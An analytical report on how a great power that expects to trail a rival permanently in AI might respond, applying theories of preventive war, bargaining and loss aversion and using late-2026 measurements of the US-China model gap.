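# How a great power that expects permanent AI inferiority would act: rationalist and loss-aversion predictions

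## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A great power is one of the few states strong enough to shape world politics well beyond its own region. Great powers watch each other's growth because a state that falls behind may later have to fight at a disadvantage or give way without fighting. For decades, political scientists have studied how states react to that prospect, focusing mostly on armies, railways, industry and nuclear weapons. More recently, some have turned to artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China as the rivals.

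This report covers an extreme case, in which the leaders of a great power conclude that a rival's lead in AI will never close, and tries to predict what they will do. The prediction depends on what the leaders believe, even if they are wrong about the lead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the American research organisation RAND argues that the pace of the technology matters less for stability than leaders' expectations about it. The state that is behind doesn't have to be China. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* discusses how Washington might respond if Beijing were ahead.

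Most of this literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses the term in this sense. Mueller's definition also requires that the system can improve itself without human help, which helps explain why anyone would expect a lead to be permanent. A country that is behind can often copy what the leader has done. But according to the essay in TIME, if AI takes over AI research, the first nation to have such AI could pull further and further ahead.

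### What the state can do

The leaders have eight broad responses open to them, and they can combine several.

- Full war against the rival, to break its power before the AI lead takes effect.
- A limited strike on the places where the rival builds its AI. Mueller lists laboratories, chip foundries, data centres and power supplies among the possible targets.
- Sabotage, from cyberattacks and tampering to the assassination of researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect this response above all: they describe a standoff in which any state's bid for AI dominance provokes its rivals to disable the project.
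- An arms build-up that makes up for weakness in AI with strength elsewhere, most obviously in nuclear forces.
- Alliance with other states that fear the same rival.
- Bargaining for access to the technology, limits on its use or guarantees of security, while the state still has something to bargain with.
- Catching up by imitation. Mueller thinks China's leaders might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American firms reach AGI first, spying on the results and trusting China to put them to better use.
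- Acceptance of a lesser position. Britain took roughly this course towards the United States at the end of the nineteenth century.

Imitation still has some value for a state that expects never to close the gap, because it can care a great deal whether it trails by six months or by ten years.

The options short of force also affect how tempting force is. The political scientist Jack Levy argues in *Preventive War* (2011) that a declining state has less reason to attack when it can find allies, arm itself or revive its economy. But he was sceptical about allies in an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). His working hypothesis there was that great powers hesitate to entrust their long-term security to others, because alliances come and go with domestic politics and treat the symptoms of a threat, not its source.

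### Preventive war and preemption

Preventive war is war begun now to stop or prevent an unfavourable shift in relative power. Levy summarises its logic as "better now than later". The state fears that decline will weaken its bargaining position, invite growing demands from the rival and perhaps lead to a later war on worse terms. The shift in power matters more than the immediate dispute between the two states. A preventive strike, which can be a limited attack or sabotage, has the same aim but stops short of full war. The standard example is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

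A state preempts when it believes an attack is about to come and wants the advantage of striking first, though it would often rather have no war at all. Levy's example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967. In the AI setting, a state that bombs a data centre because it fears the balance of power ten years from now is acting preventively, while one that hits missiles about to be launched is preempting.

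The line between prevention and preemption can blur. Levy noted in 1987 that the less time a state has to correct its decline by other means, the more its situation resembles preemption. Miles Brundage describes a borderline case in his essay in Kreps and colleagues. A government that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first, though no attack is under way.

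Levy confines preventive war to shifts in military power, while some other scholars include the loss of status or prestige. By his definition, a state that attacked because its AI firms were losing export markets would be waging preventive war only if it expected those losses to reduce its military strength. He also prefers to speak of a preventive motivation rather than of preventive wars as a type, because wars have several causes and he could think of none that the preventive motive had been sufficient to produce. The 1987 article treats the motivation as an intermediate step between a change in power and the outbreak of war. Falling behind can create the motive, but other factors can still prevent an attack.

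### When the preventive motive is strong

Levy first proposes that larger shifts in power give the declining state a stronger motive for war. The larger the rival's future advantage, the more decisively it would win a later war, and the more the declining state would have to concede to avoid one. A shift that reverses the ranking of the two states is also more dangerous than one that only narrows the gap. Small shifts can still provoke force if they carry the rival over a military threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons. Leaders who think of AGI as a threshold that a country crosses on a particular date might react to it in the same way.

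States are also more likely to act against a shift they expect to be permanent than against one they expect to pass. Levy's example is Britain in the mid-1930s. Its leaders thought Germany's gains in relative strength would be temporary, and he calls this expectation the critical factor behind their policy of appeasement. A state convinced that it will always trail in AI lacks that reason to wait.

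Leaders have a stronger motive to act when a rival is rising quickly, partly because they take the pace of its rise as a clue when they cannot tell how far it will eventually pull ahead. A fast rise also leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. Expected hostility adds to the motive, since a superior rival is more frightening if it seems likely to use its superiority.

Leaders have to weigh these losses from waiting against the losses from acting. The preventive motive is stronger when a state is more likely to win now with acceptable losses. Levy argues that this is why weak states seldom attack stronger ones whose advantage is growing, though he treats Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. Leaders considering a limited strike must also estimate how the rival would respond, how much damage the strike would do and how soon the rival could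 rebuild. If it could rebuild within a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk. The beliefs that lead a state to expect permanent inferiority, such as confidence in the rival's deep pool of talent and capital, also suggest that the rival would recover from a strike, which weakens the case for one.

States often let a power shift happen. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union or, later, China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons. Schweller (1992) claimed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, and that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war. Levy thinks the absolute claim is too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies face tighter constraints.

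Burdette and Demelash think preventive war over AI is unlikely. They also think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, which makes the lagging state the less likely attacker. But in the later version of their paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, they link the danger to the beliefs that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever develops and adopts it first will keep the benefit. Leaders who expect permanent inferiority probably already hold most of these beliefs.

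### Two ways of modelling the choice

Levy's propositions give the direction of each factor's effect. To predict what a particular government would choose, an analyst also needs an account of how leaders weigh their options. Two families of theory offer such accounts.

Rationalist theories assume that leaders have consistent aims and choose the option that serves those aims best, given what they know. Analysts usually model this choice with expected utility. They list each option's possible outcomes, assign each outcome a value, weight the values by probability and add them up. In the model, leaders choose the option with the highest total. A risky war can have a higher total than a safe peace if the peace is bad enough. The total depends on where the state could end up and how likely each outcome is, and the state's starting position has no separate weight.

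James Fearon begins *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) with the puzzle of why two rational states would ever fight. War harms both sides, so some deal ought to exist that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville in a war. If the two divide whatever is in dispute roughly 80 to 20, each gets about what it could expect from a war, without the destruction.

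One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nobody can hold it to the bargain once it is stronger. The leader in AI might sincerely offer generous terms today, but the laggard might still refuse them because it expects new demands as the gap widens. War can then break out even though both sides would have preferred an enforceable deal. Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism underlies both preventive war and preemptive attacks.

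Loss-aversion accounts come from psychology, mainly from prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect theory* that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than their final wealth. The reference point may be what they have now or what they think they ought to have. Losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. People also weigh probabilities unevenly. For instance, they give extra weight to a change from very likely to certain. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) report in *Advances in Prospect Theory* that people consistently seek risk when they must choose between a sure loss and a substantial probability of a larger one. A leader who sees permanent inferiority as a sure loss, and war as a gamble that might avert it, faces this kind of choice.

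The two approaches can lead to different predictions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state's power and bargaining leverage are now 100, and accepting the lag would leave it with 60 for certain. A preventive strike has a 50% chance of keeping it at 100 and a 50% chance of leaving it with 10 after failure and retaliation. The strike is worth 55 on average, so leaders who maximise expected utility and are indifferent to risk will accept the lag. Leaders who dislike risk will accept it even more readily.

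If the leaders measure outcomes from the 100 they have today, acceptance is a sure loss of 40, and a strike is an even chance of losing 90 or nothing. Many people would take the gamble, though it is worse on average. If the leaders instead adjusted long ago to a smaller role and measure from 50, acceptance is a gain of 10, which a strike would put at risk, so they will probably accept. The starting point can therefore reverse the choice in prospect theory, though it makes no difference to an expected-utility calculation because the options and odds are the same in both cases.

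The two predictions can also differ in the opposite direction. Leaders who regard their reduced position as tolerable may decline to risk it even when a strike would be worth more on average than acceptance.

Levy drew on both traditions. His 1987 article cited Kahneman and Tversky and assumed that states give losses more weight than gains. In 2011 he used the same research to question the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that politicians are unlikely to stake everything now on a speculative gain in the distant future. Brodie may well be right about gains, but leaders seem to take larger risks when they believe they are defending what they already have. Levy suggests that preventive war may therefore appeal to such leaders more than Brodie allowed. However, much of the evidence for prospect theory comes from individuals choosing between gambles, whereas governments decide through committees,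 staffs and rival ministries.

### Three inputs and an order of work

An analyst applying either kind of theory to the AI case needs to estimate how the leaders see their situation. The lag is the gap the leaders expect between their state and its rival, both in AI and in the power that follows from it.

Certainty is the probability that a state's leaders give to falling behind in AI and staying behind. Politicians often call a development inevitable, but Levy observed that when they say this about war, they presumably mean only that it is very likely. Leaders who call AI inferiority inevitable may mean the same. The difference between 85 per cent and 100 per cent can matter in both rationalist and loss-aversion theories, for different reasons.

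Depth is how much power and bargaining leverage leaders expect to lose because of the lag. Informed people disagree widely about this. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's view that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Fearon, in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, expects much less to change, because a state with well-protected nuclear forces can still make conquest or coercion too dangerous to try. Leaders who agree with Fearon could be certain of a permanent lag and still see little reason to go to war over it.

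Coding is how leaders classify an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to their reference point. Loss-aversion accounts require this input, unlike rationalist ones.

The analyst works in a fixed order, first estimating how deep, certain and lasting the lag looks to the leaders. The analyst then uses those estimates to derive the rationalist predictions from dynamic differentials theory (Dale Copeland's theory that dominant powers begin major wars when they expect deep and inevitable decline) and models of the commitment problem. Next, the analyst identifies the leaders' reference point and derives the loss-aversion predictions. It makes sense to compare the two sets case by case and test them on experiments, war games, statistics and history only after both have been derived.

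The analyst has to identify the reference point from evidence about what the leaders say, plan and expect before looking at what they did. Otherwise the analyst could easily see a state attack, decide that its leaders must have felt they were losing, and count the attack as support for the theory.

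## Estimating how deep, certain and lasting the lag looks

Leaders who say "we are behind in AI" could mean that their laboratories produce weaker models, that their armed forces and factories use AI less, or that they expect worse terms from the rival in future disputes. Theories of preventive war depend on the third meaning, a gap in bargaining leverage. The gap in model performance is much easier to measure, so an analyst usually has to start with it and estimate the gap in leverage from there.

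### From model performance to bargaining leverage

The performance gap is the difference in performance between each side's best models, which evaluators usually give in months or as a percentage of test scores. The gap in use is the difference in what the two sides' armed forces and economies do with AI. It can be narrower than the performance gap because a country with slightly weaker models may start using them sooner.

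In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon points out that an idea has to go through engineering, production and training before a military can use it. Even if AGI designed brilliant drone swarms, people would have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to operate the swarms. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state makes its defence industry radically more efficient, which probably depends more on society and government than on AGI. In the same collection, Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that major economies and militaries will then need more than a few years to integrate it. The first assumption, made in September 2025, looks less safe after a year of very fast progress, but the second could hold even if AGI arrives early.

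The leverage gap is how much the lag changes what each state can get from the other. It can be small even when the gap in use is enormous. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. The United States is superior in every kind of weapon, but this has given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim regime stop developing nuclear weapons.

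The analyst therefore has to estimate how much of an eight-month gap in models would show up in weapons and output, and how soon. The analyst then has to estimate which disputes the rival's advantage in weapons and output would help it win.

### Fearon's case for a shallow lag

Fearon expects well-protected nuclear forces to keep their deterrent value against AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to cover both today's models and superintelligence.

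He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a state's safety from invasion depended on its allies and on the size of its forces and economy relative to the enemy's. Relative size matters far less to a state with a secure second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

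To remove this protection, a rival with AGI would have to destroy the whole force in a surprise attack or stop nearly every weapon launched in retaliation. The surprise attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. If an attack needs 1,000 independent steps and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 37 per cent. Fearon argues that the attacker could not know its odds, because no test could supply the data to estimate them. Cyberattacks might disable the command system, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

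Fearon thinks a near-perfect defence would be harder still. The defender would face missiles that change course unpredictably, large numbers of decoys, and bombs that arrive by other routes, such as underwater drones or smuggled devices. He notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

The lagging state can also adapt, and many countermeasures do not require AGI. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy more decoys or hide weapons in new places. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, and Fearon attributes this partly to Russian worries about American missile defence.

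He then argues that nuclear weapons changed how great powers bargain. The stronger side in a conflict used to be able to defeat the weaker even if it cared less about the prize. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger one. Economic growth does little to change this, because a richer state's cities are still exposed to retaliation.

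The argument applies to vital interests, and a state cannot credibly risk nuclear war over every reef, export market or minor partner. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also accepts that conventional operations could become much more powerful, at least for a time, if only one side could find all the enemy's cyber intrusions and disable the enemy's command and surveillance systems. On his account, the lag is shallow when a state's survival is at stake but can be deeper when lesser interests are.

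### The case for a deep lag

Others fear that powerful AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Delaney describes how, once automated research has widened a small lead, the leading state might use its better AI to interfere with the rival's AI projects and to build an economic, industrial and finally military advantage, perhaps including new kinds of weapon.

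Mueller lists four powers that advocates of AGI have said it could provide:

- military and cyber offensives that other states cannot resist
- defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack
- economic growth explosive enough to transform the distribution of power
- information tools that could manipulate a rival's political system.

Fearon argues directly against the first two but has less to say against the other two. He admits that he does not know what a state could do about an AI able to brainwash or extort its leaders, though he adds that discussion becomes hard if people may attribute any power they like to AGI.

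Explosive growth is a more practical worry. It could let the leading state outspend the lagging one on aid, investment and arms for allies, even if it didn't make an invasion possible. The lagging state could hardly make a credible nuclear threat to stop a neighbour from signing a trade agreement, so it might lose most of its influence abroad even with its nuclear forces intact.

Patell and Guest themselves doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. The leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready for use. He adds that a state able to defeat its rival might still choose not to, because a confrontation could reduce its trade, divert resources from growth or put some of its cities at risk.

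Fearon's case seems stronger on invasion and disarmament, provided the lagging state keeps its forces survivable. Nobody has comparable evidence about growth or political manipulation on the scale some people expect. An analyst could reasonably conclude that the lag threatens a great power's influence far more than its existence.

### Why the leaders' own estimate counts

Leaders may disagree with the analyst, and in Mueller's view their beliefs are what matter for stability. The editors of Kreps and colleagues note that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is not technically possible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly traces the all-out race for AGI to the expectation that the first state to reach it will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

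Leaders can also underestimate the lag. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. But he reports that influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If those doubts persist and prove wrong, China could be taken by surprise. Spies can find out what a rival is building more easily than anyone can forecast its effects.

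It helps to make two estimates of the lag's depth, one based on the technical evidence and one that the leaders seem to hold. The leaders' estimate predicts their choice, while the technical estimate suggests what advisers may be telling them and whether their view is likely to change. Spending also offers some evidence of what the leaders believe. A state that spends heavily on harder-to-find missiles probably worries about its deterrent but expects to be able to preserve it.

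### The measured gap in late 2026

The US government tests Chinese models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at its release, though it was still behind the American frontier.

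Test scores suggest that the gap narrowed over the same months. Chinese models trailed US models by 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in reporting Chinese progress.

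The trend may have reversed since then. Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The pressures on Chinese laboratories included export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

These estimates put the lag at months and differ on whether it is growing or shrinking. None of them alone supports a belief in permanent inferiority. They mostly compare publicly available models, but companies have stronger ones in development. If American laboratories are holding back more than Chinese ones, the true gap is wider than the published one.

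Part of China's position also depends on American technology. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A Chinese leader might worry more about what would happen if Washington closed those channels, because an eight-month lag is less reassuring when the country can't maintain it without its rival's technology.

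### What could lock a lead in

The usual argument for a permanent lead is that AI will speed up AI research. The best evidence so far comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

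The central figure was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

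Two critics explain the same acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Once he counts that growth, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic may simply have made the same one-time gain a year later. If so, Chinese laboratories might be able to make it too, and the acceleration would be weak evidence of a self-reinforcing lead.

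Computing power could also protect a lead. Tadepalli models progress in AI software as proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power raised to the power 0.45. The model describes AI development in general, but applying it to countries gives a rough idea of the effect of a chip shortage. With equal labour and one-tenth of the computing power, the lagging state would progress at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed. The lag would keep growing for as long as the shortage lasted, unless the state could copy the leader's discoveries.

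Chips seem to matter more for research than for the final training of a model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods of building and training models had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories find better methods by running experiments, which need chips.

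### What spreads a lead

Better methods also let developers use less computation to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training computation each year for the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster reduction, between 16 and 60 times a year, based on the models that reached each level with the least computation.

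A follower with only one-tenth of the leader's training computation could match a given model after about 15 months at Epoch AI's rate, or after about seven to ten months at MIRI's rates. These estimates assume that new methods reach the follower soon after their discovery. If they do, a shortage of chips causes a long delay but doesn't by itself make that delay grow.

The assumption is weaker for some methods than for others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. He thinks they would probably do little to slow a self-reinforcing cycle of AI research. They could matter more to a country with few chips, since it would gain less from copying them.

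Open-weight models spread capability most directly, because a state can download them and use them immediately. The strongest have recently been Chinese, so they help a country such as Russia more than China. Delaney argues that a large lead may never develop if the laggard can keep stealing the weights of the leader's best models. But running many copies of a stolen model takes a lot of computing power, and China may not have enough to compete even with the same models.

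Secrecy could slow all of this down. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks that its knowledge would help competitors and that it can keep at least some of that knowledge from them.

The present evidence supports a lag of some months, perhaps more than a year, better than it supports a gap that grows forever. Leaders who expect permanent inferiority are predicting that AI-driven research will widen the gap faster than copying, theft and cheaper training can narrow it. They may sincerely believe this, but the evidence does not justify near certainty. Patell and Guest also note that a rival might expect to catch up eventually, or to gain a strategic advantage outside AI.

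### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to treat a gap in benchmark scores as a gap in power. The measured difference between American and Chinese models fell by a third between May and June, from 9 to 6 per cent, but the military balance did not shift by a third. Percentages can also mislead as measures of the models themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and two models that both score close to the maximum will look alike even if one is much better at harder work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

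A country that is eight months behind reaches each level of AI capability eight months late. It might catch up next year or never, so it is also a mistake to treat a short lag as permanent. Even if the lag stays at eight months, the gap in ability can grow. If the frontier starts moving twice as fast, eight months covers as much progress as sixteen months did before.

Analysts can also mistake leaders' certainty about one part of the problem, such as having fewer chips, for certainty about the whole. Patell and Guest note that an adversary of the United States might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. If leaders gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, they would put the chance of all three at only 12.5 per cent.

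Leaders also have to estimate the probability that the lag would be permanent. If they see an 80 per cent chance of a large lag and a 50 per cent chance that such a lag would last, their estimated chance of a large, lasting lag is 40 per cent.

### A running example

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to apply the theories to these estimates. Two great powers compete over 100 units of influence, which represent things like the alignment of smaller states, control of disputed waters and the rules of trade. The state that expects to fall behind in AI now holds 50 units. A deep lag would reduce its share to 20, and a shallow one to 45. Leaders who accept Fearon's argument might expect a lag close to the shallow one, while those who expect explosive growth in the rival's economy would expect one closer to the deep one.

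The state could instead attempt a preventive strike. If the strike succeeds, the state keeps its 50 units. If it fails, the state loses them all. It survives with its nuclear forces, but the rival gets its way in every dispute.

The more certain a lasting lag is, the less the state should expect to hold if it does nothing. Suppose the state keeps 50 units if no lasting lag develops, but loses 30 of them to a deep lag or 5 to a shallow one. Its expected holding is then 50 minus the loss multiplied by the probability of the lag.

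| Certainty of the lag | Average holding, deep lag | Average holding, shallow lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 47.5 |
| 80% | 26 | 46 |
| 100% | 20 | 45 |

The depth of the lag matters a great deal. With a 20 per cent chance of the deep lag, the state loses 6 units on average, more than it would lose from a shallow lag that is certain to come.

Duration can matter just as much. If the deep lag lasted only five of the next twenty years, the state would average 42.5 units over the full twenty years, close to the result of a permanent shallow lag. That average would be too optimistic if the rival used those five years to take things it could keep afterwards.

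The example also assumes that a successful strike brings the attacker no losses and that its effect is permanent. If the rival could rebuild within a few years, success would be worth less than 50.

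## What dynamic differentials theory predicts

Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that a state's response to an expected loss of influence depends mainly on how strong it is now and how its leaders expect the balance of military power to change. He calls this combination the dynamic differential. Two governments that expect the same loss could therefore respond in opposite ways.

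The theory is about major war. Copeland defines this as a war in which all the great powers fight at the highest intensity and one or more of them may not survive, according to *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读*, a Chinese review of his book (Wei Zongyou 2002). A strike on a rival's data centres falls far short of major war, though it could lead to one.

Copeland assumes that states are rational, want security above everything else and can never be sure what other states will want in the future. A rival with no hostile plans today may have a different government in twenty years. In a later book he also assumed that leaders care about the distant future as much as the present, are neutral towards risk and ignore their own political survival. In a roundtable on that book, published as *Economic Interdependence and War* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), he defended these assumptions as simplifications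 that an analyst can relax when a real case does not fit them.

### Who starts major wars

Copeland's central claim is that a dominant military power in decline is the state most likely to start a major war. A rising state does better to wait, because it can get what it wants more easily later. A weak state has little chance of winning. A dominant state in decline has a reason to fight soon and is still strong enough to do it.

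Germany in 1914 is one of Copeland's main examples. According to research he cites, Germany was almost as powerful as Britain, France and Russia combined. But in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the origins of the First World War, he points out that Russia had three times Germany's population and forty times its land. German leaders saw no way to stop Russia's long-term growth.

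A declining state needs less of a military advantage to attack when there are fewer great powers. In a multipolar system, which has three or more, other states can combine against an aggressor, so Copeland expects a declining state to start a major war only if it has marked military superiority. In a bipolar system, which has two, no third state is strong enough to tip the balance, so a declining state may attack when it is only roughly equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker. Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all went to war when they were about equal.

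It is hard to say whether today's system is bipolar or multipolar. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI, which suggests bipolarity. But a war between them could leave the winner exposed to Russia's nuclear arsenal, so leaders in Washington or Beijing may worry about more than one rival.

Copeland also argues that major war becomes more likely when decline looks both deep and inevitable. Inevitable here means that nothing short of war would stop the decline. Leaders could be 90 per cent sure of falling behind on current policies and still not see decline as inevitable, because they think a crash programme would prevent it.

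### Where an AI lag fits

Wei explains how Copeland divides power into three types:

- Military power is the strength of the state's armed forces.
- Economic power is the total activity of its economy, measured for example by gross national product.
- Potential power is everything it could eventually turn into economic output, including population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

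Technology is part of potential power, so an AI lag usually starts there. It reaches economic power when the rival's firms become more productive, and military power when the rival's arms industry and forces do. Some effects could skip the earlier stages. A sudden advantage in cyberattacks, for instance, could change the military balance before it changed any country's economy. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, discusses AI's effects on deterrence and the use of force separately from its effects on the resources behind national power.

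If the lag does reach the economy first, the state will have strong armed forces and a weakening economic base for some years. Copeland's theory treats this combination as especially dangerous, and Germany was in a similar position before 1914. The comparison is imperfect because Germany could not copy Russia's land or population, whereas a country that is behind in AI can copy methods, steal models or buy chips. But if AI systems came to do most of the work that people do now, computing power would matter in the way that population did for Russia, and a country short of it could not make up the difference by copying methods.

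Copeland distinguishes deep decline, which is hard to reverse, from what he calls power oscillations, in which a rival temporarily does better in an arms race or in building alliances. A state in deep decline may have economic, technological and social foundations that are steadily worsening, or it may be strong militarily but inferior in economic and potential power. According to Wei, Copeland expects such a state generally to choose preventive war. He expects a state facing an oscillation to take a harder line or provoke a crisis, but not usually to go to war.

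The measured gap between American and Chinese models is some months and has recently both widened and narrowed, so it looks more like an oscillation. Leaders would see it as the more dangerous kind of decline only if they believed that automated research would keep widening it.

### Choosing between soft and hard policies

A declining state can respond without going to war by conciliating its rival, building up its forces, applying pressure or provoking a crisis. Copeland expects leaders to prefer a milder policy if it would stop the decline.

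Harder policies are better at slowing decline, but they can start a spiral of hostility that ends in an unintended war. Softer policies reduce that danger but leave the state more exposed if its decline continues. Leaders therefore weigh the risk of falling behind against the risk of escalation. A preventive strike or a sabotage campaign counts as a very hard policy, because the attacker hopes to avoid major war but accepts some chance of causing one.

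An example with invented numbers shows how the balance can shift. Leaders in Copeland's theory want security, so the example compares policies by the state's chance of surviving as an independent power, not by its units of influence. Suppose a deep lag would give the state a 50 per cent chance of losing its independence later. A soft policy carries no risk of war now but does nothing about the lag. A hard policy has a 10 per cent chance of escalating into a war that destroys the state. If it does not escalate, it halves the chance that the lag arrives. In the last row, the lag is inevitable under either policy.

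| Chance of a deep lag under the soft policy | Survival with the soft policy | Survival with the hard policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 75% | 79% |
| 80% | 60% | 72% |
| 100%, and hard policy cannot prevent it | 50% | 45% |

The hard policy becomes the better choice once the chance of the lag passes about 36 per cent. When the lag is inevitable, the hard policy is again the worse choice, because it adds a risk of war and achieves nothing.

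Suppose the state could also start a major war, which would make it safe if it won and destroy it if it lost. If the lag is 80 per cent likely, the state would prefer war only if its chance of winning were better than 72 per cent. If the lag is inevitable, anything better than 50 per cent is enough. War looks more attractive partly because the future without it is worse and partly because the milder remedy is no longer available.

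A hard policy might keep some of its value even if the state could not prevent the lag, because the state might still make the lag less harmful by building nuclear forces that are harder to find.

### Predictions by military rank

If leaders think the AI lag will be deep and that only war could prevent it, the theory's prediction depends on how strong their armed forces are now.

A militarily dominant state is the most likely to start a major war, whether the system is bipolar or multipolar. The United States would come closest to this position if Americans concluded that China's lead in AI was permanent. Such a state would want to fight near the peak of its strength, which may come some time after its leaders first expect decline. In Jervis and colleagues, Copeland argues that Germany restrained Austria in the Balkan crisis of 1912–13 because its military build-up and work on the Kiel Canal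 were unfinished, then pushed Austria forward in 1914 when Germany was ready. Unusual caution could therefore be a sign of preparation, though if the AI gap widened quickly, the state would have less time to prepare.

Under the theory, a state roughly equal to its only serious rival could also attack, because it does not need to defeat a coalition and would face the same rival on worse terms if it waited. But it is less likely to win than a dominant state, so it should try harder to find an alternative to war.

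The prediction is less definite for the second-ranked state in a bipolar system. Copeland says only that it can "sometimes" attack. His logic suggests that it would attack when the military gap is still small, the expected decline is very deep and it has a real chance of winning. If the gap is already large, a crisis or a limited strike is more likely than a major war, but even those are risky because the state would probably lose if they escalated.

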